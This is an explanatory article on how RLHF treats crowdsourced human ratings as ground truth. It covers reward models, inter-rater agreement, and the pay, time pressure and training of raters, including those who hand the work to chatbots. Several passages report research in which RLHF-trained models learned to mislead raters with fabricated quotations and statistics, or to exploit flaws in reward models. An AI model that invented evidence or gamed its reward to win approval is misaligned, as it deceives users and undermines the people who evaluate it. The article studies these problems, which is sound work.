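# Human ratings as ground truth for aligning language models, and the errors of untrained, rushed raters

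## What does it mean to treat human ratings as ground truth?

Human ratings are people's judgements of the output of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A rater reads one or more answers to a prompt, then picks the better one, scores an answer on a scale, or marks whether it is correct. Developers train models to produce the kind of answer that raters favour, and they also cite ratings as evidence that a new model improves on an old one. Both uses are part of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend.

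Ground truth is the machine-learning term for the labels that a study treats as correct when it scores a model or method. For a program that reads handwriting, the ground truth is the letter the writer meant. An answer to an open-ended question has no such label in advance, so studies use human judgments instead. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback in text generation, describes human feedback as the gold standard for judging the quality of generated text. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, call human evaluation the "de facto ground truth metric" of much alignment work. They mean this as a warning, because crowdsourced ratings often come from untrained, anonymous people who spend perhaps a minute on the task.

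### From one prompt to a win rate

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large body of writing. Such a model often ignores instructions or makes things up, because predicting the next word of a web page is a different goal from helping a user. The standard remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and this pipeline is still the usual reference point.

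*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses a running example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. A user asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The rater prefers GPT-4's answer, and the next step of the process uses only the result of this pairwise comparison, a winner and a loser. Ramaphosa had replaced Zuma in 2018, so the winner is also the correct answer, but the rater might have picked it for its length or its cautious tone.

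For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors made such choices. To save time, they ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The dataset covered 33,000 prompts.

The developer then fits a reward model to the choices. This is a second language model, altered so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the numbers to the choices:

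P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Here r_A is the score, or reward, of answer A, and r_B is the score of answer B to the same prompt. P is the probability that a rater picks A, and exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A scores 1.5 points higher than B, the probability is 0.82, and if A scores 1.5 points lower, it is 0.18. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it, and a reward has no meaning as an absolute grade. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares these rewards to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

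Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty of -log P, where P is the probability that the formula assigned to the winner. If GPT-4's answer won and the current scores gave it a probability of 0.3, the penalty is 1.2; at 0.9 it is only 0.1. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores come to track whatever distinguishes winners from losers.

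Nothing in the formula represents truth. It does allow for mistakes, since a rater will sometimes pick the lower-scoring answer, most often when the scores are close. Christiano and colleagues, who applied the method to Atari games and simulated robots, also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when the difference is extreme. On that assumption, the predicted probability can never rise above 95%. But these mistakes are random and don't favor any particular kind of answer. If raters share a preference for confident prose, confident answers will get higher fitted scores even when they are no better.

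Next the developer trains the language model itself. The model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. No person looks at the answers during this step. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting version, since it may otherwise learn to exploit flaws in the reward model. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, trains the language model directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, so it depends on the same human labels.

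The last step is evaluation. Raters compare answers from the new model and an old one on prompts absent from both models' training data. The new model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer its answer. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, a model of the same size without this training, 85% of the time, give or take 3 points. In the formula, that corresponds to a lead of about 1.7. A separate group of raters, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. So the model had not merely learned the quirks of the 40 original raters, though this check would not detect quirks that both groups shared.

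A win is also relative. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often incorrect. Both answers may be wrong, in which case the rater has picked the less bad one.

### What developers want, what raters report, what the reward model predicts

Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities that this process tends to conflate. The oracle reward, R*, is what developers truly want, such as a correct answer or a working program. Establishing it usually takes experts, often several, working without a time limit, which is too expensive for training at scale. The human reward, R^human, is what individual raters report in practice, typically under time pressure. The training reward, R^train, is what the reward model or another automatic substitute predicts. Developers want to raise R*, but training raises R^train, and the final evaluation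 measures R^human.

To check raters' judgments, a researcher needs gold labels, which come from a stronger procedure than ordinary rating. For questions about long texts, Wen and colleagues used answers that three to five people had settled on without a time limit. For programming problems, they used an average of 34 tests per problem and counted a program as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem.

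One of Wen and colleagues' reading questions shows how a rater can approve a wrong answer. The text was about open access, the practice of making research journals free to read, and the question was whether redirecting funds could improve the publications overall or bring publishers more money. The model chose the second option, which is wrong. It supported this choice with what looked like quotations from the text, with named economists, dates and sums, including a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. Wen and colleagues class this evidence as fabricated. Even taken at face value, it concerns national economies and has little to do with publishers' income. The rater, who had three minutes, accepted the answer and cited the statistics as the reason.

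This answer earns 0 under the gold label but 1 under the rater's verdict. A reward model trained on many such verdicts will tend to score answers like this highly, and training a language model with it will then make them more common. Wen and colleagues tested this mechanism, and in their experiments RLHF raised raters' approval while barely raising correctness.

The gaps are sizable even before anyone trains a model to earn high ratings. In the programming task, raters' verdicts correlated more closely with one another (0.63) than with the gold labels (0.49), on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Reward models, in turn, are imperfect copies of raters. Ouyang and colleagues found that theirs predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the raters it had learned from, and 69.6% of those made by other raters.

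The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, and raters accept 55 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. The false positive rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. The human approval rate, the share of all answers that raters accept, is 65%. Someone who treated approval as ground truth would overestimate the model's accuracy by five percentage points, and could not detect the error without gold labels.

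### Taste, quality and correctness

Not every rating has a right answer behind it, and the case against hurried raters is much stronger for some judgements than for others.

Some ratings concern taste. Whether an assistant should sound excited or neutral depends only on what somebody prefers, and a rater asked for a personal preference needs no training to give one. Whose preference should count is a separate dispute. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers should mostly decide matters of style, because the product is theirs, while the handling of political controversy calls for a representative sample of the public.

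Raters have the final word on taste only when they have a preference to report, and even a sincere rating may not reflect one. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of behavioural research in which people gave answers without holding an opinion, or formed one on the spot from cues in the question. When they removed highly inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether an output was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

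Other ratings measure quality, such as that of a summary, against stated criteria, which a rater can misapply. In its 2020 work on summarisation, as Coyne quotes it, OpenAI defined ground truth as summaries "as good as possible, according to our judgments", where "our" refers to the researchers. A rater in such a project stands in for the researchers and has to learn what they want. Ouyang and colleagues therefore wrote detailed instructions, trained their contractors on the project and answered questions in a shared chat room.

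They also asked raters to put helpfulness first when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A careful rater comparing the same two answers to a risky request could therefore correctly prefer one in training and the other in evaluation. In a 2022 project, Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers, people hired online for small tasks, decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. This gave raters fewer instructions to misapply, but it also left unclear what their labels measured.

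Raters can be wrong about matters of fact, such as whether a drug dose is safe, because the answer does not depend on anyone's opinion. For these questions, Coyne would treat a rating as evidence and choose raters for their knowledge of the subject. Coyne adds, using medication doses as an example, that developers have no better claim than raters to know the answer. This seems fair, but a crowdworker who knows no pharmacology usually has no better claim than the developers.

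One click often mixes all of this. The rater who preferred GPT-4's answer about South Africa may have responded to the right name, the fuller reply or the polite hedge, and the label is the same in each case. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture accompanying Lambert's textbook, describes human preferences as multidimensional but "squashed into one number". Coyne recommends that developers collect separate ratings for separate qualities, though this makes the process more expensive. Without separate ratings, it is hard to know how much of a win rate depends on knowledge that the raters lacked.

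The same difficulty affects attempts to count rater errors. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, warn that the true value behind a label may be unknown or contested, and that gold labels are only a proxy for it. A rater who disagrees with a gold label may have made a mistake, but the instructions may also have been ambiguous, or the answer may have depended on personal values. The false positive rate is least ambiguous when the question has a checkable answer, as programming problems do.

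### Agreement between raters

Most rating projects have no gold labels for most items, so researchers check whether raters agree with one another instead. Many treat the majority verdict, which Harvey and colleagues call a silver label, as the truth. The simplest measure of agreement is the raw percentage of cases in which two raters give the same label. InstructGPT's main group of raters agreed 72.6% of the time.

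Raw agreement overstates how well raters agree, because two people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing two raters' agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Two raters who choose between two answers by tossing coins agree 50% of the time. With that chance rate, an observed agreement of 72.6% gives a kappa of (0.726 - 0.5) / (1 - 0.5), or about 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The correction is larger when one label dominates. Two raters who each accept 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

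Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, to scales as well as categories, and to datasets with missing ratings. According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, neither alpha nor kappa can separate systematic bias from random variation, so raters who all make the same mistake still score well.

The meaning of a low agreement score depends on the kind of judgement. Coyne notes that agreement is a sensible check when raters are tracking a fact or the developers' own standard, but not when the aim is to record the range of views in a population. If two people disagree about a drug dose, at least one is wrong, but both may be reporting their preferences accurately when they disagree about an assistant's tone.

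## Why did crowdsourced ratings become the standard measure?

Translation and summarisation researchers used to score a program's output by comparing it with a human-written text. BLEU, a common score for translation, measures how many of the output's words and short phrases also occur in the human version. ROUGE does much the same for summaries. These scores take almost no computation, and they make sense when all good outputs look alike.

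Scoring a chatbot's reply by how many words it shares with a human reply can be misleading, because good replies to the same message may have few words in common. If the human reply is "The meeting has moved to Friday", then "The meeting has moved to Monday" repeats five of the six words but is false, while "They postponed it until the end of the week" repeats only "the" but is fine. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, compared word-overlap scores with people's judgments of chatbot replies. They found a very weak correlation for casual conversations from Twitter, and none for technical conversations about Ubuntu, a computer operating system. *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification* (2016) lists the "vast space of acceptable outputs" in natural conversation among the things that these scores cannot handle.

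*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) found the same problem with ROUGE. When two summaries came from models without feedback training, the one with the higher ROUGE score was the rater's favorite about 57% of the time. When both came from a model trained on human feedback, whose summaries raters liked more, the figure fell to about 50%, which is chance. All of this work takes human judgment as the standard, so it shows that overlap scores predict people's judgments badly, but not whether those judgments are right.

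Developers also test models on exams with known answers, but much of what users want has no answer key. Ouyang and colleagues classed about 57% of their customers' prompts as open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% as classification or question answering. Their example prompts ask for five ways to regain enthusiasm for a career and a short story about a bear who befriends a seal. It is hard to see how an exam could grade that story. They also trained models on FLAN and T0, two public collections of tasks that are mostly easy to score automatically. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time, though the comparison somewhat favors InstructGPT because it had learned from the choices of similar raters.

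Ratings were also cheap, at least at first. For their 2017 experiments with games and simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues hired contractors to compare video clips one or two seconds long, which took three to five seconds per answer on average. They estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, less than a cent per label. Text takes longer to judge. Stiennon and colleagues used thousands of hours of raters' time and described their procedure as expensive. They usually collected only one label per comparison so they could cover more comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same to save money.

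Finally, the training method needs ratings because reinforcement learning requires a reward for every attempt, and nobody knows how to write a formula for helpfulness. People can often recognise good behavior that they can't define or demonstrate. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in less than an hour. A reward model learns from the comparisons and then scores many more attempts, which by their estimate cuts the human effort about a thousandfold.

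Developers need a steady supply of ratings throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues fitted the reward model only to comparisons from the start of training, a program learning the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long volleys. Once developers have a team of raters, they can easily have the same people evaluate the trained model, as Ouyang and colleagues did.

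### From video clips to public votes

The contractors in the 2017 experiments received one or two sentences of instruction per task and knew nothing about the algorithm. The games and robot tasks had built-in scores, which the researchers withheld from the learning program and used to check the results. In the robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true score. In the Atari games, human labels often worked about as well as 40% fewer error-free labels. The program trained on human labels failed to get past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. So the method first succeeded on tasks that, unlike most chatbot answers, a novice could mostly judge at a glance and that had an independent score to check the results.

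When the task was judging text, raters and researchers soon disagreed. In a 2019 project by Ziegler and colleagues, raters thought highly of summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by supervising raters closely. They recruited raters through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, and gave them paid training. They kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later fired the weakest.

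On a subset of comparisons, these raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points). The raters did well partly because they had to agree with the researchers to keep the job. The researchers' agreement with one another rose to about 95% in cases they had discussed. Discussion can make people conform, but it can also reveal things one reader missed, so some of the original disagreement was probably due to oversight rather than taste.

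For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues tested candidates on whether they ranked answers and flagged sensitive texts as the researchers did, and on how well they answered sensitive prompts. They used 75% agreement as a rough cut-off. They did not screen a second group from the same suppliers, whose members agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. The screening evidently did not make raters more consistent, though its main purpose was to find people alert to harmful content. The researchers also generally told raters to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge, which works only if raters notice what they don't know.

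For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022), Anthropic hired crowdworkers through Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. On Mechanical Turk, the researchers first looked at the most prolific workers, about 20 people who had produced some 80% of the data. They chose among them by the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. They did not filter workers by the quality of their labels, and hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for it.

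Bai and colleagues later measured how often crowdworkers and researchers agreed, and called the result, about 63%, poor. Assuming a chance rate of 50%, this corresponds to a kappa of 0.26, compared with 0.54 for the 77% agreement that Stiennon and colleagues reported.

Chatbot Arena, a public website that began collecting votes in 2023, did not select its raters. As Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena*, a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and a version of the Bradley-Terry formula turns the votes into a ranking. The designers asked for comparisons rather than scores because they could not hold so many people to a common grading standard.

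By January 2024, Chatbot Arena had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of the ranking, puts the later total at over 3 million. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all worked with the site, and its leaderboard became one of the most cited in the field.

Wen and colleagues warn that the "de facto ground truth metric" often depends on a minute's work by untrained, anonymous people. That description fits Arena's voters well but is less fair to the InstructGPT contractors, whom OpenAI screened and trained. Wen and colleagues attribute the continued use of time-limited human ratings, despite their known weaknesses, to a "lack of alternatives".

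### The case for the crowd

Researchers had reasons to trust non-experts long before RLHF. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) asked whether Mechanical Turk workers could replace the experts who usually labeled language data. They tested five tasks: recognising emotion in a text, rating how similar two words are, deciding whether one statement follows from another, putting events in order, and identifying which meaning of a word a sentence uses. On all five, the workers' labels agreed closely with existing gold labels from experts.

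This result encouraged the idea that developers can pool several cheap labels instead of paying for one expensive label. Stiennon and colleagues later found some support for this in summarisation. Where they had enough labels, taking the most common choice of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers disagreed with one another so often that a single researcher would hardly have done better.

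Even labels that look poor one by one can train a useful reward model. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on a separate set of comparisons that Anthropic had written to measure helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It picked the intended answer 86% of the time, while people averaged 75% on the same set in another group's test. The crowdworkers' labels clearly contained much information, despite the 63% agreement rate.

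Supporters of public voting can also cite direct comparisons with experts. Chiang and colleagues report that Arena's crowd votes are "in good agreement with those of expert raters". *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) drew on the preferences of thousands of Arena users, and of 58 experts who judged answers to MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. It found that strong LLM judges, language models that stand in for human raters, agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another. This is only indirect evidence about the crowd, but it suggests that experts disagree on about a fifth of such comparisons, so it would be unreasonable to expect near-perfect agreement from anyone else.

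This evidence has limits. The tasks that Snow and colleagues chose mostly require little more than fluent reading, and nobody had trained a program to make the wrong label look attractive. The Arena and MT-Bench results are closer to present uses, but they compare one set of preferences with another. An expert who votes between two answers has not necessarily checked either one, so agreement with experts is weaker evidence than agreement with gold labels.

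### Should users have the last word?

Another argument for crowd ratings is that chatbots are products for ordinary people, so ordinary people should judge them. A specialist in careers advice cannot say whether five suggestions restored somebody's enthusiasm for work. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their contractors, who had not written the prompts, could not see the context, and might misread what the user wanted. Arena's anonymous voters write their own prompts, so they know better than a trained contractor what they meant to ask.

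This argument seems right for questions of taste but fails for questions of correctness, for a reason that users would presumably accept. Someone who asks for a safe drug dose wants a dose that is safe, and would withdraw their vote for a wrong one if they learned the truth. Respect for what users want is therefore a reason not to treat their first impression as final.

Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward honest answers, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The researchers found that crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, even though clicking a link would have shown that it was broken.

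The reward model trained on such choices had a related weakness. Its most confident mistakes on Anthropic's test comparisons were all failures of honesty. In the worst case, a user asks how the US presidential election works. In one answer, the assistant admits that it doesn't know and suggests a web search. Anthropic researchers wrote the other answer as a trap. It is fluent and detailed, but it gives the number of electors as 270 and the votes needed to win as at least 250. (There are 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270.) The reward model scored the second answer much higher. The first answer is useless, but the second would leave the user with two false numbers. Bai and colleagues expected that techniques other than pure human feedback might be better for teaching honesty.

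Users may well discover some errors later, when a link fails or a program crashes, and stop trusting the model. For such errors, ratings collected a month later would be better evidence than ratings collected on the spot. But Arena's conversations averaged only 1.3 exchanges in the early data, so most people voted after a single pair of answers, before they could have acted on either. Other errors, such as a wrong date in a history lesson, may never cause the user any trouble.

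Developers also can't easily sort prompts into those users should judge and those experts should judge. Ouyang and colleagues give several examples of prompts they class as open-ended writing, including a request for an outline of an essay on the mathematician John von Neumann. The user can best judge whether the outline suits the essay, but may well be poor at judging whether it gets von Neumann's life right.

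### Human ratings in 2026

Developers have since automated part of this work. For some tasks, a program can check the answer, for instance by running tests on code or comparing a mathematical result with a known solution, and developers can use the result as the reward. Wen and colleagues tried this as a check on their own experiments. When they rewarded models for actual correctness, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often than after training on imperfect rewards.

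LLM judges have taken over another part of the human raters' work. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept human labels for helpfulness but used a model's feedback to train for harmlessness. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) recommends LLM judges as a scalable way to approximate human preferences that would otherwise be very costly to collect. Human ratings had seemed cheap compared with expert ones, but a model can judge thousands of answers for less. *FairJudge* (February 2026) describes LLM judges as a practical method for both evaluation and alignment training.

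Human ratings are still the deciding measure where no program can check the answer and the aim is to please people, as with tone, style and general helpfulness. They also still decide public rankings. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), from November, describes Arena's leaderboard as a widely cited measure of quality. Researchers also use human votes to decide which LLM judges to trust. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), which tests panels of LLM judges, explicitly treats Arena's crowd votes as ground truth when it scores the judges. A judge that marked models down for popular but wrong answers could therefore have scored worse.

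## Who are the raters, and how much time and training do they get?

Developers publish little about the people who rate their models. The Nation (2025) reports that the number of Google's contractors isn't public, and gives an estimate of up to 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten outside companies. OpenAI has more than ten thousand contractors across its projects, according to an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). Academic datasets are not always better documented. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) reviews hate speech datasets, which also depend on human labels. About half (69) either don't report how the labels were checked or are unclear about it.

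Most of the evidence therefore comes from research papers, a union's survey, and journalists with leaked documents and anonymous sources. All of it is probably skewed, because raters with a grievance have more reason to answer a union or talk to a reporter, and researchers who checked their raters carefully have more reason to describe the checks.

### Crowdworkers and volunteers

Crowdworkers often earn a fixed fee per task, so the less time they spend on each one, the more they earn per hour. Their hourly pay also depends on how long the task takes, which the fee doesn't show. An article in The Nation gives the example of a $50 assignment, which comes to about $8 an hour if it takes six hours and about $3 if it takes sixteen. Even well-meaning employers may misjudge this time, especially if they have never done the task themselves.

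Estimates put typical pay at around $2 an hour. The Nation gives that as the approximate average on Mechanical Turk, and UCLA Anderson Review reports on a letter in which US legislators cited a median of $1.77. TIME describes a study of 250 workers on the five platforms that AI companies use most to find gig workers. They spent 26.8% of their time on unpaid activities such as looking for work and taking tests, and earned an average of $2.15 an hour including that time. These figures cover many kinds of small task and an international workforce, so they are only a rough guide to what raters of chatbot answers earn.

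Platforms offer little training. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli says that workers mostly train themselves, "on their own dime".

Researchers who use these platforms can pay more and choose their workers. *What You See is What You Read?* (2023), a study of whether images match their descriptions, paid $15 to $18 an hour. It admitted only Mechanical Turk workers in four English-speaking countries with more than 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%, and it tested them on five examples. But an approval rate measures how often earlier employers accepted a worker's output, and an employer without gold labels often can't tell a careful answer from a plausible guess, so a high rate is probably better at ruling out obvious cheats than at finding good judges.

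Volunteers on public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena get no pay, training or quotas, and they set their own pace. They lose no money if they vote carelessly, and their votes count whether they glance at the answers or spend an hour checking sources. In Chatbot Arena's early data, voters averaged fewer than three votes each, so most can't have had much practice.

### Contractors at vendors

Large developers get many of their ratings through vendors, companies that hire raters on the developer's behalf. The best-documented case is Google.

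*Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), a Bloomberg investigation, drew on internal documents and accounts from six people then rating answers from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. The raters worked for vendors such as Appen and Accenture. Some earned as little as $14 an hour, and several described their training as minimal. They checked answers on subjects ranging from medication doses to state laws, in which they had no specific expertise. Deadlines for checking an answer could be as short as three minutes. A rater in Wen and colleagues' experiment had the same time limit when accepting the fabricated statistics about open access.

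Google's guidelines asked raters to make sure that answers contained no misleading information "based on your current knowledge or quick web search", but did not require a "rigorous fact check" when raters assessed helpfulness. In one example, an answer about Michael Jackson dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. The guidelines classed the error as minor, which seems reasonable for a short biography. Another example concerned evidence about the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. A small error could matter a great deal in that case, and a layperson's quick search is a much weaker safeguard.

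The raters told Alba that they didn't know where the answers came from or what happened to their feedback. Ed Stackhouse, who worked for Appen, had warned Congress in a letter that the speed required of raters could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous".

Google replied that some of these workers may have been rating tone or presentation rather than accuracy, that ratings didn't directly affect the model's output, and that it had other ways to improve accuracy. It disputed a claim that an automated system flagged raters who exceeded their time targets, and said its suppliers decided pay, hours and tasks. Appen did not respond to Bloomberg, and Accenture declined to comment on client work.

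In December 2024, Google changed what raters should do when they didn't understand a subject. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relays a TechCrunch report based on internal guidance for GlobalLogic, a vendor whose raters assess Gemini, Bard's successor. Previously, raters who lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" were supposed to skip the task. The new guidelines required them to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing or it contained harmful content that required a consent form. OpenAI had generally told its InstructGPT raters to skip what they couldn't judge.

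Google told Engadget that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that the new wording shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy. This defence is fair but limited. Someone who knows no chemistry can see that a table is broken, and the note allows Google to discount the rest of the rating, though it isn't public whether Google does so.

Google also said that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help it, in aggregate, to measure how well its systems work. If so, raters' mistakes would mostly distort Google's measurements of its progress and would affect the model itself less.

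### The survey of US data workers

In a September 2025 press release, the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA), announced a wider study, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The union and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 people in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. They shared the survey on social media and through workers' networks, so the respondents are not a random sample. Not all of them rate language models, since their job titles also include content writer and internet safety evaluator. The results are still the most detailed figures available on how rushed and how well trained such workers feel.

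The median respondent earned $15 an hour. 69% had to meet "average estimated times", targets for how long a task should take. More than half of this group said the targets often left too little time to do the task accurately. One contractor on Google projects described checking facts all day with five minutes per task. Another recalled that the head of the rating projects had told staff, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job".

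Some workers are paid only up to the target time for a task. A Telus worker gave the example of a video that might run for three hours, with five minutes allowed to check whether it broke the rules. If the worker took ten minutes, the company would pay for five. These workers aren't paid for the extra time they take to be accurate, so hourly pay doesn't remove their incentive to hurry.

About half of respondents (49%) called their training moderately effective, 36% not effective and 15% highly effective. A quarter had received no pay for the time they spent on it. AWU-CWA and TechEquity state that 87% "are regularly assigned tasks for which they are not adequately trained". This figure is somewhat inflated, because it appears to count everyone except the 13% who answered "never", including 37% who said "sometimes", which could mean once a month. Still, 46% met such tasks several times a week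 or more.

Many raters also don't know what counts as good work. Only 14% found it completely clear which standards they had to meet to stay in good standing, while 36% found the standards very unclear. A GlobalLogic worker had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that did not cover the range of answers to rate. A business specialist who had worked for Outlier, a platform that hires people to train AI, said that a reviewer with no knowledge of business had marked their work down. The specialist also said that managers preferred advising people to raise their average by doing more tasks to handling an appeal. This kind of review gives raters a reason to choose the answer the reviewer expects, even when they know it is wrong.

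These accounts show that many raters feel hurried and poorly prepared, but measuring how many extra mistakes this causes requires experiments with gold labels.

### Better-paid specialists

More recently, developers have begun to hire people with professional knowledge. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that their pay can reach or exceed $150 an hour. Brokers such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier recruit programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists to train and evaluate models for companies including OpenAI and Meta. At $150 an hour, a specialist earns ten times as much as the median respondent to the US survey.

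Rates like these do not appear typical even of the brokers' own workforce. The survey includes Outlier and Mercor workers, and its independent contractors reported a median of about $21 an hour. Most respondents (53%) were not paid for the tests they took to qualify for jobs.

Specialists may get longer for each task, but some face a harsher deadline. A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that some tasks expire after an hour, and that workers who run over earn nothing for that hour. The same worker also had an average of five minutes to read, grade and comment on essay-length texts.

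Specialists who work as raters don't always use their expertise. One respondent with a doctorate said the company had looked for experts in particular areas of biology, then gave them almost entirely the same work as people without advanced degrees. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a journalist, Osborne, checks AI-generated videos for visual flaws and inappropriate content, and says the work uses no journalism skills.

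Researchers also use the word "expert" loosely. *CommunityBench* (2026), which tests whether models can answer in a way that suits a particular online community, paid three "expert annotators" about $15 an hour. Their stated qualifications were good English and familiarity with internet culture. Those are arguably the right skills for judging whether an answer suits a Reddit community, but a reader who sees only that experts labeled the data might imagine different qualifications.

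### Raters who hand the work to AI

A rater under time pressure can ask a chatbot which answer is better. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West presented early evidence in 2023 that crowdworkers may use language models to finish tasks faster. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of how people and models judge posts about well-being, cites their work as the reason for its precautions. Its researchers told raters not to use AI, blocked AI agents that operate a web browser, and excluded labels from raters if software detected them selecting and copying a post. They acknowledge that no protocol can fully rule out AI use. For instance, a rater could photograph the screen with a phone.

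Some contractors who rate ChatGPT have since also used AI to do their work. In September 2026, Cox reported for the news site 404 Media that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI. The article draws on internal documents and three current or former contractors. On some of these projects, contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, partly to catch flattery and other sycophantic behavior. One contractor said that in a group of thousands, "there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted to using AI, saying they had felt no joy in the job and "just needed a little boost". This person shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing the "authenticity" of their work.

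Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. Neither Mercor nor the contractors said how often this happens, so it's unclear how much of the data is affected.

These raters are hard to catch. Some OpenAI contractors review other contractors' work, and an internal document forbids them to use AI detection tools because the tools are unreliable. Instead they look for repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and suspiciously fast work. The first two signs appear only when the rater has written something. When a rater just clicks on one of two answers, the main clue is speed, but honest raters in a hurry also work fast.

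When a rater uses a chatbot to choose a label, it undermines the label even if the choice is sensible. Developers pay for human ratings to learn things they can't already learn from their models, such as whether people find a reply too flattering. If the rater passes the question to a chatbot, the developer pays for a human judgment but gets a model's output. Any bias the chatbot has toward flattering replies will then look like a human preference. Developers who openly use an LLM judge at least know which model produced the labels and can test it for such biases.

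Hidden AI use also makes the usual checks unreliable. Two raters who paste the same answers into the same chatbot will often agree, so inter-rater agreement may rise even as the labels reflect less human judgment. And if researchers use the labels to validate an LLM judge, they may be comparing one model with another.

Some raters don't try to pick the better answer. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or picked the worst answer to sabotage the training. Random choices add noise to the data, and sabotage biases it toward worse answers. The contractor doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters, which is probably right for one person acting alone.

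### The Community Alignment dataset

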